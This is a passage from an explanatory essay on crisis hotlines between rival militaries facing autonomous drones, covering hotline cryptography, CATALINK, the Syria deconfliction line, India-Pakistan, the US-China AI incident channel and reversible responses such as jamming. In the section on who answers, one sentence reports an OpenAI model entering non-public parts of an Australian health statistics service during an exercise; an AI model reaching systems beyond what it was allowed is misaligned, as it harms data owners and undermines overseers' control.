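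The arrangement has outlasted much of the arms control it served. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russian officials say they remain committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A bill in Congress would write the American centre into law.

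### Secrecy and authenticity

A line can stop outsiders from reading a message (secrecy) without letting the receiver tell who sent it and that nobody has changed it (authenticity).

Both sides of the 1963 hotline used a Norwegian cipher machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods. The machine combined each character of a message with a random one from a paper tape. Couriers delivered copies of the tape to both ends through the embassies, and staff destroyed them after use. If the tape is truly random and never reused, eavesdroppers cannot work out the text, however powerful their computer. But Crypto Museum, a website about cipher machines, lists "no authentication" among the method's disadvantages.

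A simplified example with digits shows why. Suppose B wants to report that 2 drones have strayed, and the next number on the tape is 7. B adds them and sends 9, and A subtracts 7 to recover the 2. An attacker who controls the cable cannot tell what the 9 stands for, but can add 3 to it. The sum is 12, and only the last digit counts, so A receives 2. A subtracts 7, gets −5, adds 10 to return to a single digit and reads 5. A report of five stray drones looks more like a raid than a report of two. The attacker only had to guess where in the message the number was, which is easier when messages follow a fixed form.

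The usual defence is to attach a short tag that depends on both the message and a secret key. In one simple scheme, the two sides agree on a prime number p and share two secret numbers, a and b, which they use only once. The sender treats the message as a number m and calculates the tag

t = am + b (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With toy values of p = 101, a = 17 and b = 40, the message 23 gets the tag 27, because 17 × 23 + 40 = 431, which is 4 × 101 + 27. Anyone who changes the message to 24 must also change the tag to 44. Without knowing a, the attacker can only guess, with 1 chance in 101 of being right. If p is about forty digits long, guessing is hopeless.

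A valid tag shows that somebody with the key wrote the message, but not that the message is true or that the right person approved it. On the American end of the hotline, a 1985 presidential directive requires two people to take part in sending, and no message may leave without the president's explicit approval. If the two sides keep the same key for months, they must also number and date their messages. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "our drone is turning back" message and send it again the next night.

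For an incident between drones, authenticity usually matters more than secrecy. A leak might embarrass one side or reveal a weakness in its sensors, but a forged admission that it attacked on purpose could start a fight. AI has made such forgeries much easier where people identify each other by voice or face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the new threats to crisis communication. The danger is practical because, according to Electrospaces, leaders now often call each other on ordinary phones. An officer who receives an alarming call should hang up and call back on the dedicated line, where cryptographic keys confirm who is speaking.

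Forgeries can do harm even when nobody believes them, because officials begin to doubt genuine messages. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warned in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study of AI in nuclear command systems, that corrupted data could lead to paralysis or inadvertent escalation. In their table-top exercise, players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. That preference could lead an officer to believe a caller convincingly impersonating an admiral over a correctly tagged message on the screen.

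### CATALINK

The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, some of which have no direct line. No existing line lets several of the nine confer at once. Since 2019, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has been designing CATALINK, a network meant to fill both gaps. It would supplement existing hotlines.

A leader would write on the Puck, a simple device that sends text messages within minutes. A second device, the Broker, would choose a route. If ordinary networks were down, the message could travel over a permanent worldwide mesh network, in which many radio stations relay messages and route them around any that fail. Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reports on a workshop where engineers discussed how such networks had connected rescue workers in Manhattan after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The participants wanted many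 widely scattered stations, common technical standards and possibly satellites.

Extra routes help most when they fail independently. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of cutting any one route, three independent routes all fail only once in a thousand attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three run the same faulty software, one cyber attack may disable them together, and the extra routes add almost no protection.

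The designers want software that is simple enough for its users to understand every line and mathematically proven to meet its specification. The code is public, and each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts, so none would have to accept a rival's hardware. Two governments would have to swap cryptographic keys in person before their leaders could exchange messages.

CATALINK's prototype software has exchanged a few messages, but in *hotline* its developer, n2vi, calls it "a long way from a product". The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says that the Swiss and German governments support the project and that it is still seeking other states' support. The network cannot reach its goal unless most nuclear-armed states join. The Congressional Research Service reports that a separate American proposal for crisis communication among the United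 States, Russia, China, Britain and France had not won agreement by May 2026. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which may give such proposals another chance.

CATALINK would be unsuitable for reporting a stray drone, even once it is finished. n2vi wants to restrict it to heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. That restriction makes sense for nuclear war, but it would slow communication during a patrol incident. The licence allows anyone to reuse the designs, so two navies could build a separate network for their duty officers, with its own keys.

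### A message about one drone

Suppose that, in the disputed strip, A's drone jams B's and B's fires its warning burst at 02:14, but A's drone holds its fire. B's drone flies on with its radio link dead. B's duty officer might send this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Patrol drone 17, nobody aboard, carries one gun |
| Place | Last known latitude, longitude, height and heading |
| Time | Lost contact at 02:14 UTC; message written at 02:18 UTC |
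| Did it act as ordered? | No person ordered this course; we suspect a faulty sensor. No person ordered the shots |
| What we are doing | We have told our other drones to stay away. Without a link, drone 17 will turn east by 02:30 |
| What we ask | Stop jamming its control channel so that we can recall it |

B can give the position as coordinates without admitting that it crossed A's border. The question about orders needs more than a yes or no, because the drone fired as its programmers intended although nobody on duty wanted it to. B will not want to reveal the rule behind the shots, since A could use it to provoke more firing, but "no person ordered the shots" gives A the information it needs most urgently. The form should also allow "not yet known", because A would be less likely to believe B's next explanation if a confident early one proved wrong.

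B's promise that the drone will turn east by 02:30 is the most valuable part of the message, provided it arrives in time, because A can check the turn on radar but cannot check what B's officer intended.

Whether it does depends mostly on who may release it. The delays below are invented, in minutes, for a leaders' line that works like the Washington-Moscow hotline and for a line between duty officers who use a fixed form:

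| Step | Leaders' line | Officers' line |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem and check the facts | 3 | 3 |
| Write the message | 5 | 1 |
| Get approval | 15 | 1 |
| Send it and check that it is genuine | 1 | 1 |
| Translate it | 5 | 0 |
| Reach somebody who can act | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 7 |

A learns of the promise at 02:21 over the officers' line and can wait nine minutes to see whether B keeps it. The message would arrive at 02:53 over the leaders' line, long after the drone has either turned or met A's fighters. Faster transmission would hardly help, because people account for nearly all the delay.

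To get the shorter time, B's government would have to approve the form in advance. A duty officer could then release the facts once a second officer had checked them, while ministers kept control of apologies, blame and legal claims. Numbered answers in both languages would remove most of the translation, as naval signal codes do. Software could fill in the position and time as soon as the link dropped. A language model could draft a translation of any free text, and Steins notes that the American risk reduction centre has been working on AI tools for this. An officer should still read the translation, since one missing "not" would reverse the answer about the shots.

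A crisis channel that takes seven minutes is too slow to interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts ninety seconds. It may be fast enough to stop A from sending armed aircraft afterwards, and to give both sides' ministers the same facts before they meet.

### Leaders, officers and machines

Only a direct line between the machines could work during the encounter, and no rival forces are known to have one. With such a line, B's drone might send "link lost, turning home, will not fire", with a tag to prove its origin, and A's drone might respond by holding fire for thirty seconds.

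| Line | Time to a reply | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Between leaders | Tens of minutes to hours | Lie about intentions, or imitate a leader on an unprotected line |
| Between duty officers | Minutes | Give officers a false story to pass on in good faith, or imitate a voice |
| Between machines | Under a second | Send false promises, or take the keys from a captured drone |

Speed makes deception more dangerous because it leaves no time to check the message. An officer who hears that an armed drone is "turning home" can watch it for a minute and ask a question, but software that accepts the message may hold its fire while the drone closes in to attack. A trick that works against one drone will probably work against every drone with the same program. The message would also have to get through the jamming, which in this case comes from the drone that B's drone is trying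 to reach.

Engineers could reduce the harm from a false message by restricting what any message can make a drone do. A message might widen the distance between the drones, delay a shot once for a few seconds or alert a human, but never authorise an attack. A's drone should also cancel the delay if B's drone fails to turn. If each drone had its own key, B could cancel a captured drone's key without cutting off the others. With these limits, a false message could still gain an enemy a few seconds, which may be too much for a commander who expects a real attack.

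The machine line would therefore work best alongside a line between officers. Participants in the workshop Steins describes stressed the value of direct lines between military commanders, with procedures suited to each pair of rivals. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the United States has also announced plans for an incident line with China on AI risk.

### When the cryptography weakens

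One-time tags need fresh secret numbers for every message. Couriers can supply these to a few embassies but would struggle to supply hundreds of drones, so large networks usually rely on digital signatures instead. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. If somebody finds a shortcut, a forger can sign a message as an admiral and the receiver's software will accept it.

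Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported none in the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum methods faster (Otto, 2026).

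Secrecy and authenticity are vulnerable at different times. The NSA has warned that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*), so an enemy may one day read messages that leaders send now. A forged signature is useful only while the receiver still trusts the signing method, so old incident messages are in little danger of forgery. But a drone that keeps the same signature-checking chip for twenty years may be in great danger of accepting forged messages. The NSA also warned that owners may never be able to secure some of the equipment they are buying today.

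Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one such scheme, although it affected no system in use. Terminals and drones therefore need software that their owners can replace. This conflicts with the simplicity that CATALINK's designers want, because an attacker may be able to misuse the update process.

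Both sides also have to change signature methods together, or each will reject the other's genuine messages. The hotline's operators ran fax machines beside the teleprinters for about three years before switching the teleprinters off. Two navies could similarly attach both an old and a new signature to every message during the changeover, and accept only messages on which both are valid.

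## How crisis channels have been used, ignored and cut off

Even with good equipment, a crisis line fails if nobody answers, or if the officer who answers does not control the forces involved. Both failures have happened on lines between rivals, though the lines have often worked as intended. Because people made all the calls in these cases and directed nearly all of the forces, the cases are good evidence of how governments treat a line, but not much evidence of whether a call can work quickly enough when the forces are autonomous.

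### The US-Russian line over Syria

Russia began bombing Syria on September 30, 2015. American and allied aircraft had already been attacking the Islamic State there for a year. A Russian general went to the US embassy in Baghdad about an hour before the Russian strikes began and asked the Americans to keep their aircraft out of Syrian airspace. The Americans kept flying, and on October 20 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety.

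Russia asked to keep the agreement's text secret, but the Pentagon described its main terms. Pilots had to fly professionally and use agreed radio frequencies, and a telephone line on the ground would back up the radio. The Pentagon stressed that the two sides would not share intelligence or information about targets, or set up zones of cooperation. These limits kept the agreement narrow enough for two governments that supported opposite sides in the war to accept.

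The line connected the American-led coalition's air operations centre in Qatar with Russia's Hmeimim airbase on the Syrian coast. Officers told each other where and when their aircraft would operate. In 2017, as the ground forces that each side supported converged on the Euphrates, the officers also began to discuss where those forces were. American commanders said there were ten or twelve calls a day that summer. American and Russian jets flew in the same airspace for years without colliding, but the line was only part of the reason, because their pilots also had radar and radios.

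On September 17, 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, having mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. An American inquiry found two failures in communication with the Russians. Coalition officers had given the Russians the wrong location before the attack, which made it harder for them to spot the mistake. Then, when a Russian officer called during the bombing, his usual American contact was away, and he chose to wait instead of telling somebody else. During the 27 minutes he waited, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. A rule that any officer on duty can take an urgent message would have prevented much of the delay without weakening secrecy.

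Russia first suspended the memorandum in April 2017, in protest at an American strike of 59 cruise missiles on the Shayrat airbase, from which the United States said Syria had launched a chemical attack. American officers had used the telephone line to warn the Russians, who had personnel at the base. A month later, the two countries' top generals said they were ready to restore the memorandum in full. In June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian bomber, Russia announced another suspension and said it would track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. The most senior American officer, General Joseph Dunford, said the same day that the telephone line was still open.

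Suspending contact let Russia protest without shooting at anyone. It also put Russian pilots at greater risk, which probably explains why Russia did not do it for long. But both announcements came just after an attack, when a misunderstanding would have been most dangerous.

The deconfliction line was working during the clash near Khasham on February 7, 2018, but it did not prevent deaths. About 500 fighters loyal to the Syrian government, including Russians from the private military company Wagner, attacked a base east of the Euphrates where American troops were working with Syrian allies. The coalition had watched the force gather for a week and had reminded the Russians over the line that its allies were there. It said its officers talked to the Russians before, during and after the attack, and that the Russians promised not to engage coalition forces. Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary,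 later told the Senate that Russian commanders had assured the Americans "it was not their people", after which he had the attacking force destroyed. Estimates of the dead range from several dozen to about 300, none of them American.

The Russian officers may have lied, or they may not have controlled Wagner, but either way the calls did not stop the attack. They did let the Americans fire with less fear of hitting regular Russian troops. Russia's government had disowned the attackers, so it could hardly treat their deaths as an attack on Russia, and it did not retaliate.

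A state could disown a stray drone in the same way. If B's duty officer tells A that drone 17 has stopped responding to commands and that B will not object if A shoots it down, A can remove the danger without B having to respond. B would lose an expensive machine and possibly its secrets, so A has some reason to believe the admission. A would have less reason to believe a government that had often denied owning drones it had sent.

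The Syria line was less successful at protecting uncrewed aircraft. In July 2023, Russian fighters repeatedly harassed American MQ-9 drones over Syria, and a flare from one fighter damaged a drone's propeller. Russia complained that the drones had flown without the agreed coordination, while the United States accused the Russian pilots of breaking the agreed rules of behaviour. The pilots seem to have harassed the drones on purpose, as in the collision over the Black Sea that March, and a telephone line does little to prevent deliberate harassment.

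### China's unanswered calls

After the EP-3 collision near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, for about half a day. During those hours, Washington did not know the condition of the American plane's 24 crew members. Prueher was a retired admiral who had dealt with China's military leaders before, and a direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998.

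On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Americans called it a spy balloon, and China called it a weather balloon that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Nobody was aboard and China claimed the flight was an accident, so this incident is closer than most to one involving a stray drone. A crisis line should be most useful in incidents of this kind.

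American officials often conclude that Beijing treats contact as a reward for good behaviour. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, after relations had improved. On this view, China withholds contact when the United States most needs it, because doing so then puts the most pressure on Washington.

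Chinese officials and scholars object that a hotline can encourage risky operations near China's coast. They compare it to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If American commanders know that a call can settle any incident, they may send more surveillance flights and sail closer, while fear of an accident might keep them away. Lin-Greenberg described the same moral hazard for drones. China has not shown that hotlines lead to more or closer American patrols, and the United States flew patrols for decades before the two militaries had a hotline. But the objection explains why Beijing can hear an offer of better communication as a request to accept the patrols.

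A third explanation is how the Chinese government makes decisions. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act before then.

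If officials are waiting for instructions, they should start to answer within days, but if China is withholding contact as punishment, the silence should last as long as the quarrel. The half-day delay in 2001 fits Freeman's account. In 2023, China publicly refused the call, and the two defence ministers held no formal talks until April 2024. That looks like deliberate policy, although slow decisions may have played a part in the first hours.

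A line between China and the United States cannot yet be expected to work like the seven-minute officers' line between A and B, because a Chinese duty officer probably could not release even basic facts without asking permission.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a telephone line between the generals who direct their armies' operations. Their staffs normally speak every week, even when relations are poor. In February 2021 the generals used the line to renew a ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir. The ceasefire largely held for four years.

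In March 2022, however, India did not use the line after one of its crews accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. The missile, which had no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. It was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, too short for a call to change what happened. But India did not publicly admit the accident for two days, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline to tell it. Pakistan's military had tracked the missile and chose not to retaliate. India's government may not have known the cause at once and was probably embarrassed. A message form with a "cause not yet known" option would have let Indian officers confirm the accident before they could explain it.

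The fighting of May 2025 tested the line much harder. India attacked targets in Pakistan on May 7, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, who ran the Indian end of the line, said that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, but that Pakistan turned him down and told him a severe response was coming. Over the next three days, both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border and fired missiles and artillery.

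On May 10, the Pakistani general phoned Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5:00. Within hours, each side accused the other of violations, including drones over Indian cities. Ghai sent another message over the line the next day. The two men spoke again on May 12 and agreed to keep the ceasefire and consider reducing troops near the border.

President Trump said the United States had brokered the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly. Both accounts may be partly right, since American officials were calling both governments while the generals settled the time over their own line. The two generals also had that line on May 7, but they could not use it to arrange a ceasefire because neither government was ready to stop. By May 10 both governments were ready, and the generals agreed on an exact time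 in a single call.

The drones in this fighting were mostly remotely piloted or flew towards preselected targets, so the case is weak evidence about machines that choose their own actions. But it shows a problem that autonomy would make worse. The generals had 85 minutes to pass the order to every unit. A unit with a radio can receive it, but an autonomous drone that is out of contact will continue its mission after the ceasefire begins, and the other side may take this for a violation. Its owner could limit this risk by giving each drone a fixed time after which it returns unless someone renews its mission. The officers on the hotline could then also say how many drones they cannot reach and when the last will turn back.

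### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and that US officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. The two governments published their results separately. Lonergan quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

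| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The term is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the two governments probably meant the same technology. The difference would be harmless in a press release but could matter on a form, where an officer might read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced models and leave out the simple image recognition aboard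 a drone.

China's list also includes, separately from the AI channel, an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular military contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The memorandum may be more useful than the AI channel for incidents between drones, because the officers who would use it have some authority over the drones.

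China and the US held their first round of AI talks within their economic and trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks could therefore build on a working relationship at a time when military contact was more limited. But trade disputes could disrupt them, and it is unclear how quickly a warning would get from a treasury official to a fleet commander.

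On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to share testing methods, avoid misunderstandings and have a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's public summary did not list the same work areas.

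It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents met on November 19 for about an hour, which also had to cover trade. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

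In a television interview the day after the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such military pledge. Xi's broader statement about human control is compatible with the pledge, but an American official's summary does not bind Chinese commanders.

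Even if both leaders accept Bessent's wording, it would do little about the encounter between A's and B's drones. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" but then only of major actions. A warning burst from a patrol drone would not count as a major action, but it could start a crisis. The pledge also leaves open whether a human must approve each shot or only the patrol as a whole.

### Who answers, and about what

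Neither government has publicly said who will staff the AI channel, what kind of incident requires an alert or what the receiver should do next, according to EconoTimes. It cites an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. These gaps are normal for an agreement two months old, but until the governments fill them, they have only agreed to build a channel.

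The public texts also don't state whether the channel covers military systems. Bessent has spoken of alerts about a serious incident involving either side's AI models, which suggests software more than weapons. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese government network, the United States would have an obvious reason to use the new channel. But if a misprogrammed rule caused an American patrol boat to cut off a Chinese frigate, officials might argue over whether this was an AI incident, a naval incident or both.

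The two governments could avoid that argument if they defined incidents by what happened. They might require an alert whenever an uncrewed vehicle crosses an agreed line, fires without an order or stops responding to its operators near the other side's forces. The other side can see most of these events, and nobody would have to establish first whether AI caused them. But too low a threshold would also cause problems. If lost radio links alone triggered an alert, and each side lost ten a day, the officers would handle about 600 alerts a month and might soon stop reading them carefully.

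Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had published more detailed proposals about two weeks before the September summit. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be authorized to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that the country attacked might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack or an autonomous system had malfunctioned.

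Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", since they could otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's shifting descriptions of the November pledge support that concern.

Jiang's third proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded to suspicious activity, another country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Like the officers' line between A and B, it would be too slow to interrupt an automated exchange. Sisson's restriction would instead reduce the number of exchanges that begin.

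AsiaOne reported that neither government had endorsed the proposals by mid-September. It also found that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles military AI in China, while several agencies share the subject in Washington. A caller in either country therefore needs a named office and a phone number at the other end, which a general agreement between presidents does not provide.

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. They do not limit either country's AI, and neither side can verify or enforce them. That makes them easier to accept, just as the 1972 rules at sea were easier to accept than cuts in warships. It also leaves the United States with no remedy if China does not answer, and China with none if an American warning is false.

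### When rivals answer

Both sides used the Syria line so often partly because they had pilots at risk every day. The risks are less equal off the Chinese coast, where American aircraft patrol, because Chinese aircraft rarely patrol near the American mainland. China therefore gets less from a line that makes those patrols safer. It would gain more from a line that also covered American drones, whose behaviour it cannot easily predict, and its own uncrewed vessels abroad.

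Routine contact also seems to help. An American officer could call Hmeimim ten times in a day without making a concession, and Indian and Pakistani staff officers don't need a minister's approval for their weekly call. A call that happens only in a crisis becomes a political event, and officials then argue over whether to take it. The number of calls is still a poor measure of success, because a rarely used line can be valuable if the other side reliably answers. The United States and Russia opened a military line for the war in Ukraine in March 2022 and tested it every day, but had used it for only one substantive call by late November, according to Reuters.

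A rival's silence is also more informative if it normally answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival with no hostile plans answers 95 per cent of calls within ten minutes, while one preparing an attack answers only half. Silence is then ten times as likely from the attacker, 50 per cent against 5. If the peaceful rival answers only 10 per cent of calls and the attacker 5 per cent, silence is almost equally likely from both and tells the caller almost nothing. This may help explain why the United States could learn so little from China's silence in 2001. On a reliable line, however, a broken cable may look like the start of a war. Hourly tests, like those on the Washington-Moscow hotline, let operators find the fault before anyone has to interpret the silence.

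For A and B, the best preparation may therefore be a routine daily call between duty officers about the next day's patrols and any machines that have stopped responding. When a drone strays, the officers will know whom to call and will not need permission to answer. They will still need something to offer each other, such as an order to hold fire or turn back, and what they can offer depends on whether the machines have already done anything irreversible.

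## Responses that can be undone

Reversible responses leave both governments room to change course once they know what happened. If A's drone has only jammed B's, A's duty officer can use the crisis line to offer to stop, whereas if it has shot B's drone down, A can offer little beyond an apology and compensation. People use the word "reversible" loosely, though. Switching off a jammer ends the jamming, but the drone it jammed may already have crashed and sunk.

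Whether a response can be undone depends on whether the side that acted can end the effect, whether and how fast somebody can repair the damage, and whether the target believes that the effect will end and that repair is possible. A response often meets some of these conditions but not others. For example, B might get its drone back undamaged after a week, but have spent that week mobilising because its ministers didn't expect the drone to be returned. During a crisis, the target's belief usually matters most because its leaders have to act before they find out whether they were right.

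### Five ways to treat an intruding drone

A's commanders could respond to B's stray drone in at least five ways, listed here from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| A's response | Can A end the effect? | Can anyone repair the damage, and how fast? | Will B believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track it by radar or camera | Yes, at once | There is none, though A keeps what it learned | Usually, unless A uses a radar that aims weapons |
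| Warn it by radio, lights or flares | Yes, at once | There is none | Usually, if B's software recognises the signal |
| Jam its control link or navigation | Yes, within seconds | Nothing to repair if the drone survives; months to replace it if it crashes | Hardly, until B sees the link return |
| Capture it | Yes, by handing it back | Days or weeks, but B cannot recover secrets that A has copied | Only if A has returned machines before |
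| Destroy it | No | Only by replacing it | B knows that the loss is permanent, but may believe that A will stop there |

A response near the top of the table can still cause alarm. In December 2018, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it. Even by Japan's account, the radar damaged nothing, but the two countries, both American allies, took until June 2024 to agree on how to prevent a repeat.

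How far a capture can be undone depends on what the captor does with the machine. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider, a small uncrewed research craft, from the sea off the Philippines. China returned it five days later, and the dispute soon faded. In September 2022, an Iranian warship released two American uncrewed sailing boats a day after seizing them, but the US Navy said their cameras were missing. Iran never returned the RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone it captured in 2011, and later displayed what it called a copy. With an autonomous craft, losing the software may be more serious than losing the hardware, because whoever copies the software can study how every craft of that type will react. The owner can undo that damage only by rewriting the software for the whole fleet.

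### Jamming and the fate of the drone

Electronic weapons affect a target only while they are engaging it, according to CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025*, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces. How a drone behaves while jammed depends on its programming. Many drones respond to a lost control link by flying home or circling until the link returns. B's drone can probably get home if A jams only the control link, but if A also jams satellite navigation, a cheap drone may lose its way and hit a hillside or run out of fuel over the sea.

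Equipment for jamming satellite navigation is common, and Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes its use as rampant. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) reports that Russia has many systems that can jam GPS receivers within a local area and may disrupt the guidance of uncrewed aircraft. Jamming does not damage the satellites, so navigation returns across the area once the jamming stops. But A cannot be sure that its jamming will do no lasting harm, because the result depends on software that A has never seen.

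A can improve the odds by leaving satellite navigation alone and jamming the control link in bursts. If A jams for 40 seconds and then pauses for 20, B's operators can use each pause to order the drone home, and they can see that the jamming stops. They could also use the pauses to direct an attack, so this method suits a drone that is still far from any possible target.

Someone, or some rule, must also switch the jammer off to end the effect. An autonomous patrol boat carrying a jammer may lose contact with its base, perhaps because B is jamming it in return, and then nobody can tell it to stop. Engineers could have the jammer switch itself off after a minute unless an officer renews the order, like a drone that returns unless someone renews its mission.

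### Cyber attacks that the attacker can reverse

Computer attacks look easier to undo because they can change data without breaking anything physical. *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) proposed four ways to make them reversible. An attacker could encrypt the victim's programs or data and supply the key when the conflict ends. It could scramble them according to a recorded plan and later run the plan backwards. It could intercept messages and deliver them later. Or it could make working computers display false error messages and eventually reveal the deception. In each case the victim temporarily loses the use of a system, and the attacker can restore it faster than the victim could.

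An attacker who can reverse a cyberattack can offer to restore the system as part of a settlement. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the researcher Max Smeets says that US Cyber Command may be interested in reversible attacks partly for this coercive value. He adds that commanders also have more legal options if they can reverse damage to bystanders.

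Restoration can fail. A victim may disconnect its computers from the internet, which prevents the attacker from repairing them. Its staff may also load the wrong backups and end up with programs that do not work together. Rowe points out that some attacks also do harm that no key can reverse. For example, a patient on a computer-controlled respirator can die during a delay. An autonomous aircraft may likewise crash long before the attacker sends the key, although an autonomous boat might only drift.

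Rowe's main case is the wave of attacks on Georgian websites during Russia's invasion in August 2008. The attackers mostly flooded the sites with traffic or defaced them, and repair was fairly simple once they stopped. But during the attacks, the Georgian government could not use its sites to tell citizens what to do. Rowe also thinks the attacks would have continued for some time even if Georgia had surrendered, because the organisers had mostly coordinated them in advance. Autonomous attack software would have the same weakness unless its owner built in a way to stop it.

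Victims have good reason to doubt that an attack is reversible. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya encrypted computers in Ukraine and then in many other countries. It displayed a ransom demand, which made the damage look reversible, but its makers had left no practical way to recover the data. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. After NotPetya, a cautious official would treat encrypted files as lost until a key had restored them.

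Rowe suggests that attackers digitally sign their attacks, so that the victim knows who can reverse them, and that a neutral body such as the United Nations hold the key needed to do so. That body could repair the two sides' systems in alternating stages, so that neither gained much by recovering first. A neutral key-holder would help if the attacker were dishonest, but even a correct key cannot restore files that the victim has since altered. The two governments would also have to agree on the key-holder, either during a conflict or beforehand, when asking for one would amount to announcing an attack. Rowe adds that the attacker could prove it had removed everything by showing that no signed code remained, but this would not reassure a victim who suspected that there was unsigned code as well.

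### Dazzling and blinding satellites

A satellite that photographs the ground has a telescope that focuses light onto a sensor. Hendrickx's *Peresvet* describes dazzling a satellite as swamping its sensor with light brighter than the scene, so that it temporarily cannot form an image. Blinding permanently damages the satellite's optics, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Non-Kinetic Physical Attack*.

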